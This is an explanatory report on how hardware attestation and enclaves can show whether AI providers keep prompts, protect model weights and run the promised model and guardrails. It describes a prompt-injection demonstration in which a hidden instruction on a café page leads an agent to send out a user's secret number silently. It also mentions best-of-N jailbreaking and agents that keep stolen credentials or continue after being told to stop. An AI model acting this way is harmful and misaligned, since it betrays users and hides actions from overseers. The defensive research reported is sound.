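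Cohere, a Canadian AI company, started offering its encrypted Model Vault on September 16, 2026. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that the company publishes the approved measurements as signed releases, which are also recorded in Rekor, a public log for software signatures. On AMD servers, a program on the customer's side checks the signature on a release, compares its values with the server's evidence and refuses to connect if they differ. On Intel servers, Intel's attestation service makes the comparison and gives the hash of the list it used, so the customer can hash the published list and confirm that the two match.

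It is less clear how much of Cohere's code outsiders can read. The documentation says the code is open source and has a reproducible build, but Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported on launch day that the company still planned to open the full serving software. A customer can settle the question by trying to rebuild the image. If that isn't possible, customers can use the log to confirm that Cohere gave them all the same list, but they still have to trust Cohere about what the software does.

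### When the code stays secret

Some companies publish their whole system. TikTok released its private inference software as open source in December 2025, according to *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026). Others will probably refuse, because their model-serving software contains engineering that competitors would like to copy. OpenAI faces this choice with Private Inference. The usual compromise is to let an outside firm read the code in confidence, as NCC Group did for Google. But the firm reads only one version, and a company with weekly releases would put out about fifty more before the next annual review.

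In 2004 Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble argued that users care about what a program does, not which file it is. They proposed property-based attestation, which gives evidence about a property of the program, such as "does not store prompts", instead of its hash. In one version, a trusted third party certifies that certain programs have the property. Imamura objects that such a certificate proves only that the third party signed it, not that anyone inspected the code, and proposes replacing the third party with two public programs that run inside enclaves.

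One of them is an attestable build, which Hugenroth and colleagues introduced in 2025. The company puts its secret source code into an enclave that contains a compiler. The enclave hashes the source, compiles it, measures the result and signs a certificate that links the two. The other, Imamura's own contribution, is an attestable audit. A second enclave hashes the same source, runs tests on it and signs the verdict. In simplified form, the certificates are:

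`build = Sign( m_builder || H(h_S || h_C || m_B) )`

`audit = Sign( m_auditor || H(h_S || h_C || h_X || A || verdict) )`

Here h_S is the hash of the source code, h_C is the hash of the build settings, and m_B is the measurement of the finished program. A describes the tests and their settings, which are public, and h_X is the hash of any private material the tests need, such as a mathematical proof. The measurements m_builder and m_auditor identify the two enclaves' own software.

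The company gives both certificates to the hospital's verifier, along with the values inside them. The verifier checks the signatures and confirms that m_builder and m_auditor match the public versions of the two tools. It then checks that h_S and h_C are the same in both certificates, and that m_B matches the measurement the running server reports. If the company audits clean code but compiles a doctored version, the two source hashes differ. If it obtains both certificates honestly and then runs something else, the server's measurement doesn't match m_B. If it modifies the auditor to approve everything, m_auditor doesn't match the public version. The hospital never sees the source or the binary and doesn't need a reproducible build of the company's program.

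Imamura's prototype covers only part of this design. An enclave on an Intel processor takes a Python script, checks its syntax and scans it with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes. It produces a valid signed report containing the script's hash and the result. The prototype shows that ordinary testing tools can run in an enclave, but neither test could establish that a large AI service discards its users' prompts.

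Zero-knowledge proofs can also prove facts about secret data, without trusting any chip. Imamura considers them impractical here because they take more work as the computation grows, and compiling or testing a large program is a heavy computation. With enclaves, the hospital must still trust the chip makers, the compiler and the testing tools. A compromised compiler could insert a backdoor into every program and still produce valid certificates, so experts need to be able to inspect both tools. The TEE.fail attack extracts signing keys with equipment that costs less than $1,000, and a company that runs the tools on its own premises could use a stolen key to forge both certificates. Imamura therefore recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud provider that has no reason to cheat either side.

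The company can reuse the certificates for every server that runs the same program, but it has to repeat the build and the audit if a chip maker revokes the firmware version that the tools ran on. If the build isn't reproducible, the new program may have a different measurement, and the company then has to replace the old program on all its servers. An audit of the source also may not cover a library that the server supplies when the program runs, so the server's own attestation has to account for that library.

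How much the hospital learns depends mostly on the tests. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, shows only that nothing went wrong during that run. It would probably miss a program that saves prompts only when they mention a certain patient. Taint analysis is closer to what the hospital needs because it traces whether data from a prompt can reach a disk or a network connection. A formal proof can rule out such a path completely, but it covers only the paths that the people who wrote it thought to include. If they forgot crash reports, which can contain whatever was in memory, prompts could still leak that way.

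The tests also have to work against a company that knows them in advance. Because the test settings are public, the company can revise its code in private until it passes. It could also write code comments to mislead an AI auditor. It can run many audits and show the hospital only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises customers to specify which audits they require. Few hospitals would know what to ask for, so a regulator or an industry body would probably have to write the list.

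## Can hardware show that a provider does not read or keep users' data?

"We do not read or keep your data" contains several promises, and a successful hardware check settles only some of them. Suppose the hospital's software has verified the server's report, found the measurement in a public log and encrypted the prompt so that only the enclave can read it. Each promise then stands as follows:

| Promise | Does attestation cover it? |
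|---|---|
| The cloud provider that owns the machine can't read prompts in memory | Yes, as long as the chip works as designed |
| The AI company's staff can't read prompts | Yes, if they try to reach the memory from outside. Only with verified code, if the program itself could let them in |
| The approved program doesn't log prompts | Only if someone has verified the code |
| Nothing remains once the user has the answer | Only if someone has verified the code, and only for copies inside the enclave |
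| The company doesn't train models on prompts | Only if someone has verified that the code lets no readable copy out |
| Courts and safety reviewers don't see prompts | No, although verified code can limit what the company is able to show them |

Memory encryption stops the cloud provider's administrators and the AI company's staff from reading users' data directly from memory. But the AI company writes the program that processes the data, and could build in a way for its staff to read it.

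Deletion is harder to show. The chip destroys the enclave's memory key when the enclave stops, which makes any data left in its memory unreadable, but a busy model server may run for weeks without stopping. Until it stops, the program determines what gets erased. If a readable copy has left the enclave, no later attestation can show that the company deleted the data, because another copy could exist.

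An attestation covers only the machine that signed it, and training happens on other machines, often months later. OpenAI promises not to train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says the company has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. The hospital can check these promises only indirectly, by establishing that no readable copy of its prompts left the enclave. Even that wouldn't cover a transcript that a doctor pastes into a support request.

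The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* reports that OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in a lawsuit with the New York Times. A company can't hand over prompts it didn't keep and couldn't read, so a verified enclave limits what a court can get. But a court might order the company to start keeping prompts. The company would then have to release a new program, whose measurement would appear in the log. The hospital's software would accept the new program like any other update, unless someone had read the code and reported the change.

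### How a genuine enclave can log prompts

The hardware shields the enclave's memory but doesn't stop the program inside from sending data out, because the program has to return an answer to the hospital. The chip cannot distinguish an encrypted answer for the hospital from an encrypted copy for the company's archive. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues point out in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) that running software in a confidential virtual machine does not restrict its network traffic or what it writes to disk.

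*Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026), on zero data retention (ZDR), gives the example of an approved program that returns the correct answer but also logs the prompt to the untrusted host. In November 2026 Phala, a provider that relies on enclaves, disclosed that an attacker could read customers' requests even though the hardware worked as designed.

Data can also leak without any logging. While a model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. A server may reuse that memory for the next request. If a bug makes the server read entries left over from Alice's medical records, they can affect Bob's answer. Kang notes that this can happen even when every memory access is valid, so tools that look for memory errors would probably miss the leak.

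### Proving that a program keeps nothing

An expert who reads the code can find such mistakes, but can hardly consider every way the program might run. A formal proof covers every possible run, within a mathematical model of the program. In December 2026, Kang's lab at the University of Illinois presented two systems with such proofs, together called Confine.

The lab designed the first system, Verity, with verification in mind. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with about 600 million parameters. The proofs show that the service runs the model correctly and that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model. As a formula:

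`Answer(q, w, s) = Answer(q, w, s')`

Here q is the request, w is the model, and s and s' are any two memory states that earlier requests could have left behind. Anything left of Alice's request is part of s, so it can't affect Bob's answer. Verity's proofs also show that the service returns an answer only through the encrypted connection of the client who asked for it. They also cover how the service starts its worker processes and reuses their private memory.

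Bastion, which the lab developed with Intrinsic Technologies, uses an unmodified version of llama2.c, a deliberately simple program for running Meta's Llama 2 models. The proof shows that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and that it can write output only to one private pipe, a channel to another program on the same machine. This holds for any weights with the layout of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, so a company could retrain the model without a new proof. The proof covers only privacy and doesn't show that the model's answers are correct.

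Both proofs depend on attestation to show that the server loaded the proven program, on the hardware to protect the memory, and on the mathematical model to match how the real machine behaves. With Bastion, somebody also has to check the program at the other end of the pipe, because it could log everything it receives.

A leading company's service is still a long way from this. The software around the model is probably a bigger obstacle than the model's size, since Bastion's proof holds whatever the weights are. A commercial server answers many customers at once, spreads one model over many GPUs, lets the model search the web, and changes every few weeks. Shiina and colleagues ran a model with 32 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Verity's, on vLLM, a model server much closer to commercial practice. They had no proof about vLLM, and their design relies on it to keep users' requests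 apart and not to communicate with the outside.

### Why AI companies want to look across requests

Guarantees as strict as these would also prevent some safety monitoring. A program whose only output is the answer can't warn anyone that a user is planning an attack. If its answers depend only on the current request, it can't react to a pattern that builds up over hundreds of requests.

The policy page Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking. An attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Suppose each version has a 0.5% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

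`1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 0.92`

A filter that checks one request and keeps no record of it can't link it to the other 499. Anthropic makes the same argument about espionage and extortion campaigns, in which each request can look harmless on its own. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. OpenAI also worries about people who coordinate across accounts and agents that carry on after their user has told them to stop.

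These are good reasons to compare requests over time, but they don't show who has to hold the requests in the meantime or whether any employee has to read them. Monitoring can also break a provider's promise not to keep data. MiniMax, an AI provider, acknowledged that its security system had saved links from prompts and later opened them, including some links from requests that were supposed to have zero data retention.

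### Anthropic's 30 days and the customer-held alternative

Anthropic first chose to hold the requests itself. Since June 9, 2026, it has kept prompts and answers for at least 30 days when customers use its most capable models, even if they have a zero data retention agreement for other models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, the newest of which are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic keeps data longer if the data is subject to a safety investigation or the law requires it.

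Anthropic says that, by default, no employee can read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may look at one in some cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't change or suppress. This protects the hospital better against a curious reviewer than against Anthropic, which runs the log, although eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and audit logs of access. Without those additions, an outsider can't verify any of this and has to rely on the contract and on auditors.

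Many customers in regulated industries objected to the policy. On September 1 Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated monitoring reads a rolling window of this traffic and looks for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop biological weapons. Pogorelec reports that when the monitoring finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" without prompts or answers for the customer's security team. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, so the data stays in that provider's environment.

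During the transition, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw this arrangement. In the new system, customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a hospital that turns on only the storage doesn't rule out human review.

Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped define the requirements. They wanted to know who holds the data and the keys, what data automated review can access, and when a human may look at it. A bank can check where the data and keys are because both are in its own account, and its storage logs should record when the monitoring system reads a file. But the monitoring system has to decrypt the conversations to analyse them. Anthropic's announcement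 describes storage, keys and access rules, but no attestation that would let the bank confirm which program reads the conversations. The bank also can't see from its own account whether the servers that ran the model kept another copy of the conversations.

### OpenAI's safety signals and sealed servers

OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing on August 19, two weeks before Anthropic's alternative, and presented it as a way to keep offering zero data retention. It said some other deployments required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, which conflicted with many organisations' security obligations. In OpenAI's system, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. The company is also developing a version that stores the content on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that OpenAI's staff don't have. Automated systems compare related requests. If they find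 a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity and decides whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can share the underlying content if it wants to appeal.

"Zero data retention" has therefore come to mean that OpenAI keeps no data, even though the customer may have to keep a lot of it. A hospital that used to discard its prompts now has an archive that it must protect and that a court could order it to produce.

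The signal is small, but it still contains information about the prompts. With 8 categories and 4 levels of severity, for example, each signal would be one of 32 possibilities, or 5 bits. A thousand reviews could then carry up to 5,000 bits, enough for about 600 characters of text. A system working as intended would reveal far less, since most signals would be the same. But someone could secretly alter the reviewing program to use the categories as a code and spell out a patient's record over many requests. Shiina and colleagues note that OpenAI's September white paper on the system limits what each review may disclose but leaves open how much repeated reviews disclose together.

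Customers would therefore want to verify the reviewing program as well as the one that runs the model. The exception for suspected child sexual abuse images complicates this, because it requires a path from a customer's request to a human reviewer. An auditor has to establish that nothing else can travel along that path, rather than just confirm that no path exists. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali of OpenAI argues that attestation and encryption can support both safety checks and privacy. That would require running the reviewing program in an enclave and letting someone outside the company examine it.

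Private Safety Processing covers stored conversations and their review, and Private Inference is supposed to protect prompts while the model processes them. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced the two together as "Private Intelligence" at its developer conference on September 29. In Private Inference, prompts and answers stay encrypted in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". OpenAI has ambitions beyond business customers. Its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* says the team wants users' data to remain private "even from OpenAI", and mentions ChatGPT and future consumer devices.

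OpenAI had not announced a price for Private Inference when the trial began, 凤凰网 reported. Only the small group of customers in the trial can connect to a Private Inference server and request its attestation, so everyone else still has only OpenAI's promise. How much the trial customers can check depends on whether OpenAI gives them the measurements and either the code or a trustworthy audit of it.

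### A log of everything that leaves

Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany take a different approach to data that has to leave an enclave. Under their rule, "confine or declare", a user's data and anything computed from it stay inside the enclave unless the software first writes an entry in a log that the user can read. The entry contains the exact data, the recipient and the reason.

A demonstration of the idea used invented data. A user gave an AI agent a secret reference number and told it not to send the number to anyone. Later the user asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to include the number in a second web request and not to mention this. The agent obeyed and replied with only the opening hours, but the log contained the second request, including the number. The user reported the incident to the provider without revealing the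 number, and another AI agent investigated inside the enclave. Its report identified the web page as the cause and left out the number. That report also went into the log before the provider received it.

Their prototype, CORDE, uses two enclaves, one for the agent and the model and another for the log. When the agent requests a web search, its enclave first sends an entry to the log, then sends the search only if it receives confirmation.

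The AI company runs both machines, so it might try to hide entries afterwards. To prevent this, the log numbers each user's entries. When the hospital asks for its records, it includes a nonce and receives two kinds of signed statement, here in simplified form:

`latest = Sign_L(hospital || nonce || n)`

`entry_i = Sign_L(hospital || i || contents_i)`

L is a key that the log's enclave created, n is the number of the latest entry, and there must be one signed entry for every i from 1 to n. Suppose n is 3 and the company withholds entry 2. The hospital has a signed statement that there are three entries but has received only two, so its software reports an error. If the company instead sent an old statement from when n was 1, the nonce in it would be wrong.

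The company could also keep two logs, write the entries to one and show the hospital the other. Before sending any data, the hospital's software therefore checks which log the agent's enclave uses, and it later accepts only signatures made with that log's key. Saved conversations need similar protection, since another server might open them while the user is offline. The log's enclave holds their decryption key and releases it only to servers that run the approved program and use the same log.

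The company can still destroy the log or refuse to show it, but it can't pass off an incomplete log as complete. A crash can produce the same error as a cover-up, and the user may be unable to tell which it was. Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider will avoid visible errors because they damage trust. That seems reasonable for a company that depends on its reputation, but less so for one under pressure from a court or an intelligence agency. They also assume that the provider won't disguise data in the entries, for example by encrypting it with a key that only the provider has. If it did, the entry would remain in the log, where someone could question it.

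Logging increased the average task time by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, on 723 test tasks with a confidential H100 GPU. The percentage increase would be larger with a faster model, because the model's own work took up nearly all of the time. All 13,402 requests that arrived at the outside services matched an entry in the log.

These tests don't prove that the software never sends anything without logging it. The team wrote a tool that checks the agent's code, including the libraries it calls, for hidden ways to write data out, and the code passed. The tool doesn't check vLLM or the functions that send data, so people have to review those parts. The design also doesn't address what outsiders can infer from timing or what recipients do with the data.

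Such a log would let the hospital see every one of OpenAI's safety signals and notice if there were suspiciously many, though it wouldn't reduce what the signals reveal. An attacker with an account would get the same view and could learn which requests set off an alarm. OpenAI and Anthropic already accept some of this risk, since both send alerts to the customer.

The hospital would also need a way to review the entries. In the tests, the agent made between 18 and 19 outside requests per task. At a thousand tasks a day, that comes to about 18,500 entries, far more than the hospital's staff could read.

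## Can hardware show that a model is protected from theft and is the one promised?

Model security involves three separate claims: that nobody can copy the weights, that nobody has altered them (for example, to make the model play down one drug's side effects), and that the model answering is the one the company advertised.

A hash of the weights can show that they have been altered. It can also help identify the model if someone trustworthy has linked the hash to the model's name. But it doesn't protect against theft, since a stolen copy has the same hash as the original. To prevent theft, the company has to keep the unencrypted weights where attackers can't read them.

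### Releasing the key only to an approved enclave

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a way to do this on a cloud provider's servers. It is a reference design and doesn't describe how Anthropic runs Claude.

The AI company first encrypts the weights W with a data key d. It then encrypts d with a second key, k, which never leaves a key management service, a system that uses keys on request without revealing them:

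`stored files = Enc_d(W) and Enc_k(d)`

The company can keep both files in ordinary cloud storage, because a thief who copies them can't read the weights without k. A server obtains the model in four steps:

1. The cloud provider's software starts an enclave and copies the encrypted weights into it.
2. The enclave creates a temporary key pair. It sends the key service Enc_k(d) and an attestation that contains the public half of the pair, pk.
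3. The key service checks the attestation's signature and compares the measurement with the approved one. If they match, it decrypts d and returns Enc_pk(d).
4. The enclave recovers d, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

If the cloud provider alters the program, the measurement changes and the key service does not send the key. Red Hat and the open-source community Tinfoil are exploring a similar design in which the user also checks the enclave before sending data.

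The security of the encrypted weights depends heavily on who runs the key service. The cloud provider's service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the AI company's administrator account there can find the encrypted weights, edit the access policy and decrypt them. The provider could also bypass the policy. If the AI company runs the key service on its own machine, it avoids this problem but has to build a secure service and check attestations correctly, which is difficult. It can also put the key service inside the enclave so that the key never leaves protected memory, but this is hard with some current enclaves because they have no permanent storage. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

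The program in the enclave has to decrypt the weights, so it could also send them out. The AI company and the cloud provider therefore both need to read its source code, and neither should have sole control over compiling it. Under this design, the build should preferably be reproducible. If it isn't, an expert can use a tool to look for differences between the finished program and its source. The build tools need checking too. In 2016, researchers showed at a security conference that a set of tools for building enclaves downloaded components over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

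Finally, the cloud provider restricts its own staff. It can leave its remote-management software out of the virtual machines and limit who can copy or reconfigure them. Outsiders can't easily verify these restrictions. Amazon says its Nitro servers give its operators no access, and in 2023 it had NCC Group examine that claim.

### What an attacker could still do

The design assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. It also assumes that the AI company, the cloud provider and the customer each treat the other two as possible attackers.

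Some of the risks it lists come from components that the AI company buys. The processor or AI chip might have a flaw, someone might have tampered with a part before delivery, or an attacker might have stolen an attestation key. The company can introduce other risks itself. It might approve an enclave that runs in debug mode, which lets the host look inside. A bug in the code that reads the weights file might let an attacker take over the enclave. If the company forgets to remove a flawed old version of the program from the key service's approved list, an attacker can start that version, break into it and wait for the key. Thieves can also take the encrypted files and keep them until they obtain the key or someone breaks the encryption.

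The design treats the AI chip as a single device and doesn't cover the security of the links between chips, which matters for any model too large to fit on one chip.

An enclave also has to release the model's answers, and a competitor can train its own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, says Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in skills such as coding or hacking. Anthropic has introduced defences, including paraphrasing some of the text that its Fable 5 model writes between steps, but calls them "not yet highly robust". People can also misuse a model without copying it. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that gave them access to Anthropic's unreleased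 Mythos Preview for about two weeks, though they never reached its weights.

To check whether the key service has ever released the key to an unapproved machine, a government needs the service's logs and a reason to believe they are complete. If the key service runs in an enclave, its attestation can show which release rules it follows. Otherwise the government has to trust the company or send an auditor.

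### Copies outside the enclave

Even perfect evidence about the servers that answer customers would cover only some of the copies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to running the model and warn that an insecure backup could defeat it. A model normally exists in unencrypted form before the company prepares it for the enclave, and the weights may be in several other places:

- Training clusters hold the weights while the model learns, and usually save copies along the way so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work.
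- Storage systems hold backups and earlier versions.
- Researchers need direct access to the weights to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose) or to study how it works internally.
- Evaluators test the model before release, possibly on servers that aren't part of the customer service.

An attestation can show that an enclave protects one copy of the model, but not that no other copies exist. The company could delete the unencrypted weights after preparing the model, or also train the model in an enclave. An outsider can't verify the deletion, for the same reason that the hospital can't verify that its prompts were deleted. Training in an enclave would be better evidence, but the outsider would have to check every machine that ever held the unencrypted weights.

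Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft written with security staff from AI companies, try to cover all these uses. They would put every system that touches the weights in guarded zones of a network with no outside connection. They call these zones "Weight Enclaves", although a zone is a section of a data centre and not a feature of a chip. Special hardware limits how fast data can leave each zone. For example, a model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 8 × 10^12 bits. If the limit is one million bits per second, copying it takes at least

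`8 × 10^12 / 10^6 = 8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 93 days`

The security team would have three months to notice, even if the thief had broken every other defence. But this works only if the model is much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. Training one model across several sites also becomes hard, because the sites constantly exchange large amounts of data. The draft suggests carrying encrypted disks between them, but says that such training may prove infeasible.

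Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* shows how uncertain companies are about isolated networks. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that they were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would slow down its staff, though it had not focused on matching physical security. It planned to move some model-serving systems into isolated environments soon.

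### RAND's security levels

How much protection a model's weights need depends on who wants to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for increasingly capable attackers. These range from opportunistic criminals to states with very large resources, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a co-author's company. The summary reports 38 distinct ways to attack. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 and SL5 are for state-backed operations, and SL5 is supposed to withstand even the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

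For SL4 and SL5, RAND strongly recommends enclaves where they are available. The enclave has to resist physical attacks, create and store the key for the weights inside itself, and run only audited and signed code. The first condition is a problem for current AI chips, because their makers don't intend them to withstand physical attacks. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also depend on an enclave in the main processor to isolate their memory. Even an enclave that runs only approved operations may leak the weights if an attacker can combine those operations in an unexpected way. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for new hardware to protect weights where ordinary enclaves aren't secure enough.

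Anthropic's current protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They don't cover sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks, and the company says no leading developer can yet stop those, according to rud.is. Its August report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights and a list of permitted programs. Six of the controls have caveats, but Anthropic blacked these out, and readers can't tell which six controls they apply to.

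Outside groups have tried to judge AI companies' security from public documents and known incidents, which are weak evidence about what a skilled attacker would find. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3. AI Lab Watch noted that Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended security from about SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's abilities, but found too little detail to consider the plans credible.

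Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argued that this had to include such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host the weights and could probably get at them if a senior executive approved. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections cover its cloud environments too. Anthropic's staff also replied that the scenario was out of scope because a May 2025 policy update had excluded sophisticated insiders. Habryka objected that a cloud provider's employees aren't Anthropic's insiders, but put the chance of an attempt within a year at only about 6%.

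Attested key release could help settle this kind of dispute, because the parties could check which machines can decrypt the weights instead of arguing about what "insider" means. It would help much less if the cloud provider also ran the key service or controlled the root of trust, because the company suspected of theft would then be vouching for its own machines.

An auditor with inside access could also examine the training clusters and backups. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) recommends this kind of audit. Outsiders would use confidential information to verify companies' safety and security claims, and would review internal uses of models as well as public products. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the safety frameworks of five large developers sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

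Anthropic has allowed such access on another subject. It gave unpublished material to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR judged that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. No comparable review of a leading developer's weight security appears to be public. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

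### Which model is answering?

The hospital's check on its server doesn't automatically identify the model. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave's program is a loader that can run many models. A server could therefore produce the approved measurement while running a cheaper model than the one the hospital pays for.

One solution is to include the hash of the weights in the measurement. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works with Gramine, a tool for running ordinary programs in Intel enclaves. The developer lists "trusted files", and Gramine includes their hashes in the measurement. If the operator later swaps one of these files, the hash no longer matches and the enclave can't use it. Gramine also has a list of "allowed files", which it doesn't check, so a reviewer has to confirm that the weights are on the trusted list.

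Alternatively, the program can hash the weights as it loads them and put the result, h_W, in the report's free field alongside the nonce and the connection key:

`signature = Sign_K(m || H(nonce || pk || h_W) || v)`

The measurement m shows that the approved program computed h_W, the hash that identifies the weights. Computing this hash adds little work. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) gives the size of Llama 2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, as 140 GB. At one gigabyte per second, a server could hash it in 2 minutes and 20 seconds, and would only have to do so when it loads the model.

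The hospital still needs a reference value for h_W. If the weights are public, anyone can compute it, although companies often store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, which changes the hash. If the weights are secret, the hash has to come from the company, which could publish the hash of a weaker model under its best model's name. With only that hash, the hospital could confirm that the model is the same as last month, or the same as other customers get. To learn more, it needs someone who has tested the model to vouch for the hash.

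The weights are also only part of a product. According to rud.is, Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but more extensive filters to block dangerous requests. The two would have the same h_W, so a customer could tell them apart only if the attestation also covered the filters. The system prompt and the settings that control how long a model works on an answer can also change its behaviour.

A matching hash also can't show that the weights were sound to begin with. If a saboteur tampers with the model during training, the company will hash, sign and distribute the sabotaged version. The hospital can detect only changes made after someone recorded the reference value.

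Anthropic has built a check that answers come from a particular set of weights, and reported in October 2026 that a prototype of this "inference verification" runs on its production service. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic and caught one rare, harmless error. This should help Anthropic detect tampering, but its announcement doesn't describe any way for customers to run the check.

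### Signed test results and filters

LAMINATOR extends attestation from the identity of a model to its properties. Suppose a company says its model answers 90% of a set of medical questions correctly. As in an attestable audit, an enclave can run the test and sign the score together with the hashes of the weights and the questions. If the hospital's server later reports the same h_W, the hospital knows that the score belongs to the model it is using. Duddu and colleagues propose similar certificates for fairness, resistance to misleading inputs and the make-up of the training data. An "inference card" does the same for a single answer. In simplified form:

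`card = Sign_K(m || H(h_W || H(prompt) || H(answer)))`

They describe the overhead as negligible for a program that already runs in an enclave. But the hardware can only show that a computation ran on certain files. It can't show where a dataset came from or whether the test was a good one, so their system also relies on certificates from people or organisations that the verifier trusts.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to guardrails, which are programs that check what goes into or comes out of an AI system and can block it. Developers may claim to use a guardrail but leave it out to save money. In this system, a public program containing the guardrail runs in an enclave and handles all the agent's inputs and outputs. The developer loads the private agent afterwards, so its instructions stay secret. For each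 answer, the enclave signs the program's measurement together with a hash of the user's request and the answer.

To test it, they changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, and altered a byte of the attestation and the agent's answer 100 times each. The checks caught every change. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent's answers 25% to 38% slower than on an ordinary server. Creating an attestation took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. The enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, because the whole system had to fit in memory. These figures don't cover protecting a large model, since the agent called OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the internet.

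That also limits what the proof shows about the model's identity. The public code can show which outside service the agent contacts, but the enclave can't measure the model that service runs. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust the service.

Jin and colleagues also warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety. One of the guardrails they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can practise against it until harmful answers get through, and each of those answers will come with a valid proof. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. They suggest letting developers load only text instructions, which the enclave can't execute as code.

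### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A company could also use mathematics instead of a chip to prove which model answered. It would publish a commitment to its weights, such as a hash, and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The hospital could then verify that the committed weights produced the answer to its prompt, without seeing the weights. But the company's server could still read the prompt, and the proof would not stop a thief from copying the weights.

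The main obstacle, as with proofs about secret code, is the amount of computation. Duddu and colleagues report computing time only for training. For a simple statistical model with 1,024 input variables and about 262,000 records, one pass through the data took 72 seconds, including the proof. This figure is at least two years old and can't be converted into a time per answer, but a large language model has hundreds of millions of times as many parameters as that simple model. Until proofs require much less computation, a company that wants to prove which secret model answered each request will probably have to use enclaves.

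For models with public weights, there may be a cheaper alternative to both. Gupta and colleagues split the work between two servers so that neither learns anything about the prompt, and the user can check the answer against information published with the weights. Their method is 11 to 14 times faster than an earlier private system that lacked this check, and each server does no more work than it would to run the model normally. With Llama 2-70B, the user stores 179 MB instead of the full 140 GB. The prompt is no longer private if the two operators collude, so a hospital would want operators with different owners and, ideally, in different countries.

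## How far can the hardware itself be trusted, and who can test it?

All the checks so far assume that the chip works as its maker says and that nobody has copied its secret key. The hospital can pay an expert to read the AI company's code, but the expert can't inspect most of what happens inside the processor. AMD has published part of the firmware for its security processor, but it gives outsiders no documentation of how the chip protects the root secret behind its signing keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) calls the security processor and the hardware under it "completely proprietary black boxes".

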